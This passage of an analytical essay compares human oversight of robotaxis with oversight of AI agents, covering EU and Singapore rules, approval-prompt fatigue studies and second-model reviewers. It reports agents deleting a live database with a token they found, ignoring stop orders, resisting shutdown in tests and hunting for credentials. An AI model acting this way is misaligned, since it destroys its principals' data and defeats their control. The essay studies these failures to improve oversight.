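Three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, a larger failure left robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. The vehicles were from Apollo Go, the service run by the technology company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that at least 100 vehicles were affected.

Some of the stalled cars were on Wuhan's ring roads, where other drivers ran into the back of them, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road before the police came. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger, whose car displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, but the emergency button connected the passenger to an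 employee, who said the passenger could get out.

凤凰网科技 attributes the stall to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which made the cars stop where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought this was more likely than a fault in the driving software, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. By September, Baidu's cars were back in some outer districts, but the company had still not published a cause.

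In San Francisco, the requests reached the control room, but there were too few people to answer them. In Wuhan, supervisors probably couldn't reach the cars at all. If the connection failed, having more supervisors per car would have made no difference. Passengers needed a working telephone line and people who could drive to them.

Roadside work needs its own staffing calculation because each job takes much longer than a remote answer. SFCTA counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand during the San Francisco blackout. If each retrieval took one person an hour (an assumption), the retrievals took at least 63 hours of staff time, compared with about 58 hours for 30-second answers at all 7,000 dark signals.

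China's government quickly suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding vehicles to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reported that some cities have since begun to issue permits again after a safety review.

In August the Chinese government issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which takes effect next July (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). The draft submitted for approval in June required a vehicle to find a reasonable course of action by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. 凤凰网科技 summarises this rule as a ban on leaving the problem to remote assistance.

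This rule deals with both failures better than a minimum number of supervisors would, provided that stopping in a live lane doesn't count as a reasonable course of action. Regulators could test it before they approve a larger fleet. The company would simulate one evening when requests rise tenfold and another when nobody answers, then report how many cars blocked a road and for how long.

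## What current rules ask of people who oversee AI agents

Supervisors of driverless vehicles usually work under a statute or for a company that answers to a regulator. People who oversee AI agents have far fewer rules to follow. The main law is the European Union's AI Act, whose rules on human oversight do not apply yet. There is also voluntary guidance, such as Singapore's, and AI companies write codes for their own models.

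Germany's technical supervisor role is a useful standard to compare all of these rules against. It requires a named, qualified person who must judge the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and deactivate the vehicle when necessary. That person must have enough information to do both, and the role also requires a log.

The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, already applies to some agents. It lets people demand human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, such as a refusal of credit. The applicant can then appeal to a person, but nobody has to supervise the agent while it works.

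### Which agents count as high-risk

The AI Act's oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. A system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of how independently it acts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams, parts of policing and the safe running of critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in certain products that need safety approval under other EU laws.

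An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, even if it does nothing else. The agent that proposes to refund 412 customers of an online shop is on neither list, although it can edit code and send money. The omission makes some sense because the Act's oversight rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a botched refund mostly hurts the shop. But it leaves many of the most capable agents outside the rules.

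A company can also bring an agent under the rules by accident. For example, an employee might ask a general office agent to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, normally the company that developed the system. Narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt unless the system profiles people, which ranking applicants usually involves.

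The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these rules. Article 14, on human oversight, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The same delay applies to Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems.

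### Abilities instead of duties

Article 14 tells providers how to design the system. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

1. understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret its output correctly;
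4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The AI Act's duty to monitor for anomalies goes further than German road law, under which a supervisor's main duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal. An overseer under the AI Act should be able to notice a fault like the slipped camera on the shuttle. Recital 73, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the system should help the person judge when and how to intervene, and should have built-in limits that it cannot override.

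Article 14 requires only that a person be able to do all these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not oblige the overseer to watch, judge or stop anything. The agent generally does not have to wait for approval either. It can act first and leave a person to reverse the result, which works for a calendar entry but not for a sent email.

The "safe state" has the same weakness, because the article doesn't define it for software. The provider of an agent that makes payments has to decide for itself what a safe halt looks like halfway through a batch. German law, by contrast, specifies what a vehicle does in a minimal-risk state, and an engineer can test whether the vehicle reaches that state.

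### Two people to confirm a face

Only remote biometric identification systems need a person's approval before anyone acts on their output. These systems compare people, such as faces in a crowd, with a database, usually without those people taking part. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it.

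Suppose each of the two people would wrongly confirm one false match in 50. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in 2,500. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because they look at the same blurred picture and both know that the system has suggested a match. It would help if neither saw the other's answer before giving their own, as with the second opinion proposed above for school buses. The word "separately" implies this, but the article does not explicitly require it.

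The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate there under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained, so the rule may not apply where people need it most.

### What the company that uses the agent must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent arguably lacks the necessary authority.

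The Act doesn't define competence. It requires no equivalent of the German engineering degree or the manufacturer's annual course, and it imposes no general duty to tell an authority who the overseer is. In a commentary on Article 26, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies against treating an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It says the evidence is a named reviewer, that person's power to decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems get escalated, and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. Companies would be sensible to follow this list, but it isn't in Article 26 itself.

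If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty applies even if the system has raised no alert. If rejected applicants complain that a recruitment agent rejects everyone with a career gap, the company may have to switch it off, much as a Swiss operator may have to stop a shuttle after a passenger calls. The employee overseeing the system has no such duty under the Act, and so has weaker legal grounds for stopping it against a manager's wishes.

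Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Financial institutions meet this duty by following their existing internal governance rules, so oversight of a bank's lending agent depends on rules written for banks.

Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if those logs are under their control. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified a match. It has no equally specific rule for other high-risk systems, so a recruitment agent's log could show that the agent rejected an applicant without showing whether anyone had checked the decision.

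### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has written guidance specifically for AI agents. Its digital ministry, MDDI, presented the first version in January 2026 as the first of its kind in the world (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide (*Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*), and companies don't have to follow it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published version 1.5 in May (*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

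The framework is much closer than the AI Act to the German duty to judge proposals. It says organisations should define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, especially before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. The shop's agent should therefore ask before it sends the refunds, because the framework lists payments as an example of irreversible actions. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, so it focuses human oversight on a few decisions.

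It also recommends that the person receive a short, clear request that states the risk, without pages of raw logs. If the overseers are unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default, just as the car stays behind the broken-down van until someone answers.

In one of the framework's cases, on recruitment, the software company X0PA keeps human decisions at shortlisting and final selection, and trains users to look out for cases its agents handle badly, such as candidates with unusual careers. This training is more useful than a general warning about automation bias because recruiters learn which applications to read again.

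IMDA also wants organisations to check whether their overseers are still paying attention. It suggests tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change the agent's proposals, since few rejections or changes may mean they are approving proposals without checking them. The rejection rate shows little in a small sample if the agent is nearly always right. If one proposal in 200 is wrong, a careful reviewer should reject about ten in 2,000, so a reviewer who has rejected none may be missing errors.

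The framework is looser than German law about naming a person. Under it, each agent should have its own identity, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. But a department can't review a request, and a supervising agent still needs a person to oversee it. The framework does hold humans accountable elsewhere for what agents do, so the looser wording may concern record-keeping more than responsibility. Requiring a person's name in every case would still be better.

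### Microsoft's rules for its own models

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself and opened it to public consultation (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

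These rules correspond to what German law requires of the vehicle, which must obey a deactivation order and must stop at the solid line unless it has permission to cross. A supervisor can't do much with a machine that breaks either rule. Microsoft tracks this possibility as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), which includes models that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down.

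The ban on hidden reasoning is meant to give people the information they need, but IMDA warns that the reasoning a model displays may not be what led to its action. An overseer who reads that an agent issued a refund because the customer paid twice should therefore still check whether the customer did.

Codes of conduct and vehicle permits also differ in enforcement. The German manufacturer must show an authority that deactivation works before the vehicle carries passengers. Microsoft's draft code describes how the company wants to train its models, and Microsoft can rewrite it. The draft doesn't cover other developers' models, some of which Microsoft uses in its products.

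### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these often mistakenly assume people can provide the oversight required. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to Green, research shows that people follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and struggle to tell the two apart even when the system provides an explanation.

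Second, Green argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to the official who was supposed to catch its errors. This is close to Elish's argument about crumple zones, but Green applies it to lawmakers. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

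Article 14 deals with automation bias by enabling people to remain aware of it, but someone who knows about the bias may approve the next request just as quickly.

A defender of the Act can reply that it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and testing. German law similarly requires the vehicle to drive safely without anyone watching. This reply is sound as long as providers meet the other requirements properly, but Green worries that they will do less to meet them because a person is overseeing the system.

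Another reply is that overseeing an agent can be easier than the tasks in much of Green's evidence. An official who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't look up whether it is right, but an agent's supervisor can check the order database to see whether a customer paid twice. I think this is the better of the two replies, but supervisors can still get plain facts wrong, as the one in Austin did about whether the school bus had its lights flashing.

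Green's demand for evidence still holds after both replies, and meeting it doesn't require getting rid of overseers. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". Regulators could read that word as requiring providers to test overseers with planted errors, as a control room could, and to report the results. The power to stop an agent needs less evidence, because stopping it can be useful even when the overseer can't judge each of its decisions.

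### No approved operating area

The rules in the two fields differ most on where the machine may operate. A driverless vehicle in Germany may use only roads that an authority has approved.

The AI Act has nothing like this for agents. A provider must state the system's intended purpose, but this resembles a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. The stated purpose doesn't list the databases, accounts and payment systems that an agent may access at a particular company. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also assesses for itself whether the system meets the requirements.

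Singapore's framework leaves organisations to set the limits on their agents. They should give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforce this with access controls rather than written instructions. People should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its IT requests by how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is barred from handling the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

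Companies can also test the limits set on an agent. The consultancy Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights to try to get restricted information out of an agent at the property company City Developments Limited. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, expanded its use of coding agents in stages. At first, it gave them only to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools.

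In all these cases, the organisation that benefits from the agent also decides where it may operate. That is acceptable for an agent that stays inside its owner's systems, where mistakes would mostly harm the owner. The case for outside approval is stronger when an agent can act on systems that many people depend on, such as a power grid or a public register, because these are shared, like roads.

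| Part of the German arrangement | Closest counterpart for AI agents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A named, qualified person | AI Act: competent, trained people with authority and support | A set qualification and a name that the authorities know |
| A duty to judge proposals | AI Act: two people verify some biometric matches; Singapore: approval at checkpoints | A binding duty for most agents |
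| A duty to stop the machine | AI Act: the deployer must suspend a risky system | A duty on the person at the screen |
| A machine that obeys and stops safely | AI Act: a stop function; Microsoft's draft: no resisting shutdown | A definition of a safe state |
| Information for the decision | AI Act: output that people can interpret; Singapore: short requests that state the risk | Binding rules on what each request must contain |
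| A log of supervision | AI Act: automatic logs, kept for at least six months | A specific duty to record approvals, except for some biometric matches |
| An approved operating area | Singapore: limits that organisations set for themselves | Approval by an authority |

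## Approving and stopping the actions of AI agents

For most AI agents, no law requires a person to approve what they do, so the companies that build and use them decide when an agent must ask for approval. The usual method is a permission prompt, in which the agent asks a person to allow a specific action before taking it. This resembles the request a driverless car sends when it is stuck behind a broken-down van, but it happens far more often. Cruise's cars needed help from a person every few miles, while a coding agent can send one user dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day.

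### One change to a customer database

Suppose a company's customer database stores each customer's full name in one field, and the company wants to split it into separate fields for first and last names. An employee gives the job to Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. The agent checks how the database is organised, writes a program that splits the names, and tests it on a copy. It then runs the program on the live database of 80,000 customers and deletes the old field.

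The agent's settings determine which of these steps trigger an approval prompt. In manual mode, Claude Code can read files freely but needs approval to run a command or change a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The employee therefore gets prompts for writing the program, testing it, running it on the live data and deleting the old field, mixed in with many more for trivial commands.

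The prompt for the live run might show only `python3 split_names.py --live`. To find out whether the program deletes anything, the employee would have to read its code, whereas a supervisor of driverless cars at least gets a picture of the road. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, identifies prompts that show commands but not their effects as a common weakness. Uninformative prompts contributed to the mishandling in 31 of the reports.

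Claude Code also lets users turn off approval prompts by clicking "don't ask again" or writing a rule. If the employee gets tired of approving harmless test runs on a copy of the data and allows every command that starts with `python3`, the run on the live database will also go ahead without a prompt, because its command starts with the same word. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools stop treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only show that the user is tired.

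Broad permission rules are common. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow a whole programming language such as Python, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

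An agent can also ask on its own initiative. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions help with vague instructions but are a weak safeguard against harm. In tests in *SEAM* (2026), agents that operate a computer through its screen often took a harmful action even after opening the page that showed the harm. With one DeepSeek model, this happened in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the information appeared. A rule requiring the agent to ask before every deletion doesn't depend on the agent recognising the danger.

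### What people let through

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It suspects that many users approve by reflex. This is plausible, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it, since most of the requested actions are harmless.

A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may often reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger, so the two rates measure different things. Still, users evidently read plans and have opinions about them. The employee could judge "split the names, check the result, then delete the old field" much more easily than a line of code.

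Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions and found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, user interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages).

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing their method, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be true of ordinary mistakes, but preventing damage is not among the five most common reasons users interrupted. They most often did so to supply missing context or correct the agent (32%), or because it was slow or doing too much (17%). Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and the action takes long enough to interrupt.

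The strongest evidence about approval prompts comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked with the agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

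This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as the number of requests grows. Some of it could have another cause, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an employee working on a real customer database. But even their early rate was very low for commands meant to look dangerous.

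Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it was arguing for replacing the prompts. Independent studies are therefore important, although most of them rely on self-reports.

### Careful with the code, less careful with the actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

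People who checked the agent's code carefully were only slightly less likely than others to approve its actions without close review. Among careful code reviewers, 61% often did this for some type of action, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. This matters because reviewing the code afterwards won't reveal everything the agent did. The program that splits the names could be perfect even if a separate command, approved without close review, has deleted the backup.

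Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems were also less careful than others with six of the seven types of action. A training course that warns about approval fatigue seems unlikely to change much.

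In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about prompts believed they read them carefully, while 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

A technical supervisor in the control room has no stake in the passenger's trip, but the person who approves an agent's actions usually also wants the task finished. The employee waiting for the names to be split therefore has an added reason to click "yes". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists the roles that one user has to combine: pursuing a goal, granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing consequences.

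People can check an agent's finished work instead of approving each step, but they miss errors this way too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, and participants knew that these covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

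A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the task just before, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that errors planted to test an overseer's attention would have to appear often to maintain it.

Better displays may give supervisors only limited help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

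### One harmful approval every five days

Suppose a user gets 200 prompts a day and 0.5% of them are harmful (both figures are invented). That makes one harmful prompt a day. If the user catches 80% of harmful prompts, one gets through every five days on average.

The table shows the effect of a falling catch rate, using the testers' rates early (17%) and late (5%) in a session and a year of 250 working days.

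| Catch rate | Harmful approvals per day | Harmful approvals per year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 125 |
| 17% | 0.83 | 208 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 238 |

Most of these mistakes would be small, such as a deleted scratch file. At a catch rate of 5%, the prompts would stop only about a dozen harmful actions a year. Answering the prompts, at 15 seconds each, would take 50 minutes of every working day.

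When people catch so few harmful actions, reducing the number the agent can attempt makes more sense than trying to raise the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 5% to 17% prevents 30 harmful approvals a year. Halving the share of harmful prompts, for example by withholding access to the live database until the agent needs it, prevents about 119.

### Asking less often

Asking the user to approve every action gives them a chance to catch each mistake, but it also uses up their attention on harmless requests. Using a model of a reviewer who gets tired, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking more often makes the outcome less safe beyond a certain point. The model assumes the fatigue effect and was not tested with people, so it shows what could happen but not where that point lies.

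The obvious remedy is to ask the user to approve only the riskier actions. Suppose a rule sends the user only 20 of the 200 daily requests, including 95% of the harmful ones. With an average of one harmful request a day, the rule misses 0.05 a day. If the user catches 80% of the harmful requests they see, they miss another 0.19, for a total of 0.24. A user who reviews all 200 and still catches 80% would miss slightly fewer, 0.20. But the rule does better if reviewing all 200 lowers the user's catch rate below 76%, which seems almost certain.

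The calculation assumes that a user with 20 prompts is more attentive than one with 200. The best independent experiment on this assumption provides little support for it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were part of its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or adding travel insurance for $12. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

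| Method | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model screens the actions | 44 | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The model chose its questions well, but people still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. Having fewer prompts did not make them stricter. The simulated day took only a couple of minutes, so they had little time to tire. Some approvals were also reasonable. For example, most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport, which the study counted as going too far.

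The rules did worst because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were prompted about. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

Participants in this experiment blocked far more than the 13.6% blocked in Anthropic's test. The actions came with plain descriptions, and seven of the 18 should have been refused, so participants had reason to expect more that they should refuse. Anthropic's test had a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work.

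An agent that asks for approval based on risk can also ask for more than a yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of request on Amazon's agent platform. One asks for a simple confirmation, and the other hands control back to the person, who can change the details. The second kind resembles setting waypoints for a car. It would suit the live run on the database, where the employee might want to start with 100 customers.

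### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic made it the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision.

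The review has two stages. A quick first check blocks anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second check reconsiders what the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also let through a larger share of dangerous actions, with misses rising from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

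With only 52 cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise erasing its history. The reviewer thus fails to judge whether a particular exception is acceptable, which is also what the supervisor must decide at the broken-down van.

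In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In the example with 200 prompts a day, that would leave one harmful action every nine days. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. Having a person check everything the model lets through would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have brought back all the prompts.

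Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose the mode themselves and may base that choice on the task.

Using a second model to check actions makes sense for routine work, especially since many users would otherwise switch the prompts off. The case is much weaker for the customer database, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The employee could let auto mode handle the program and the tests, but decide personally whether to run the program on the live data and whether to delete the old field. The prompt for each decision should state the action's effect in plain words, such as "changes 80,000 customer records; you can undo this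 until Friday".

### Nine seconds

AI Incident Database's *Railway API* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running an Anthropic model, was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a separate copy for tests.

The agent found a long-lived access token, a kind of password for programs, stored on disk. It used the token to send the cloud company Railway a command that deleted a storage volume. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and Railway's system did not require confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported.

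Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog that people who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but programs that sent the same command did not. People probably needed this safeguard less, since they act slowly and usually know what they're deleting. Railway has since extended it to programs.

A stop button would not have helped PocketOS, because a single command did all the damage. A permission prompt might have helped if someone had read it. A token that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion, and the 48-hour delay would have left time to undo it.

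### Four ways to stop an agent

Stopping an agent can mean ending its process, withdrawing its credentials, cancelling its queued work, or reversing its actions. If a company can do only one of these, the damage may continue after the agent has stopped.

Ending the process means closing the program that runs the agent, so that it can't choose any further actions. The agent may not obey a typed "stop", so the user also needs a control outside the agent that ends the process without its cooperation. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests.

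Software can trigger this stop too. If the reviewer in auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there's no user to ask, it ends the process, like a car that parks itself when nobody in the control room answers.

Commands that the agent has already sent may keep running after the process ends, because the database or cloud service is carrying them out on another computer. Withdrawing the agent's credentials (the passwords and tokens that give it access) stops it from sending new commands, even when nobody can find the process. But this works only for credentials the company knows the agent has, and PocketOS's agent had found one by itself.

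It seems safer to end an agent's process before withdrawing its password. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that ran into a login error and began searching files for other credentials. Withdrawing a password from a running agent could set off the same search.

Cancelling queued work stops actions that have not yet run. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If the cluster had already accepted the deletions, shutting down the agent would probably not have stopped them, and someone would have had to find and empty the queue.

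Reversing changes is the only one of the four that helps after an agent has acted. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones. The estimate comes from a model's judgement of individual actions, and an action is reversible only if a backup works. In October 2026 an agent with access to a live server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a Swedish reality show weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Months of work were lost and the show could not air, which suggests that nobody had a usable copy.

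### Looking for a minimal-risk state

A driverless car that stands still with its hazard lights on is usually safer than one that drives on with a fault. An AI agent can always stop too, but whether stopping is safe depends on what it has left half done.

The employee might stop the name-splitting program at any of these points:

| When the agent stops | Condition of the database | Safest next step |
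|---|---|---|
| Before the live run | Unchanged | None needed |
| Halfway through, with the website still using the old field | Some customers have new fields that nothing uses yet | Leave it, or continue later |
| Halfway through, with the website already using the new fields | The remaining customers appear without names | Switch the website back to the old field |
| After deleting the old field | Any name that the program split wrongly is hard to repair | Restore the old field from a backup |

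The second and third rows differ only in when the website switches to the new fields. If the agent fills in all the new fields first, then switches the website, and deletes the old field a week later, it can stop safely at almost any point. If it switches the website first, stopping halfway is worse than either finishing or never starting. So the database has a minimal-risk state if somebody plans the work that way, whereas a car's manufacturer builds one in for every trip.

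Database transactions are another way to create a safe stopping point. A money transfer between two accounts in the same database can run as a transaction, which means that the database carries out both halves or neither. If the agent stops after taking the money out, the database puts it back. Two separate banks usually share no such mechanism, so stopping midway leaves the customer without the money in either account. The safe course is then to complete the transfer or send the money back.

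A supervisor can stop the online shop's refunds partway through with little harm, because each refund is complete in itself. If the agent stops after the two-hundredth, 212 customers are left waiting. When it restarts, however, it may pay the first 200 customers again unless there is a reliable record of who has been paid.

People who oversee agents therefore need two stop commands, as the Cruise case suggested for cars. One stops the agent immediately, such as when it is deleting the wrong files. The other stops it at the next safe point, such as when a transfer or migration has become doubtful. A company can make the choice easier by marking the safe points in the plan the user approves.

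A company could also test the arrangement beforehand by running the task on a copy of the database, shutting the agent down at 100 random moments, and counting how often the customer records still worked. The results would give a provider concrete evidence of whether the agent stops in a "safe state", a term the EU's AI Act leaves undefined.

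## How many AI agents one person can supervise

An employee who has set an agent to split the names in a customer database spends much of the time waiting, so the obvious next step is to start a second agent, and then a third. More than twenty years ago, robotics researchers worked out a way to estimate the largest number of machines one person can serve. Olsen and Goodrich called this number fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and computed it from how long a machine runs unaided and how long each intervention takes.

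$$\text{Fan-out} = \frac{\text{time unaided} + \text{time per intervention}}{\text{time per intervention}}$$

### Twenty minutes alone, four minutes of checking

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes, then needs a person to spend four minutes checking the result and setting the next task. Each agent takes up four of every 24 minutes of the person's time, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is (20 + 4) / 4 = 6.

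One person can supervise at most six agents, and only if the agents finish at regular intervals and the person never takes a break. If the runs and checks vary randomly in length, each of the six agents waits nearly six minutes on average, according to the same kind of queueing calculation used for vehicles. The person may also need time to remember what an agent was doing. If that takes two minutes, the fan-out falls to 4.3.

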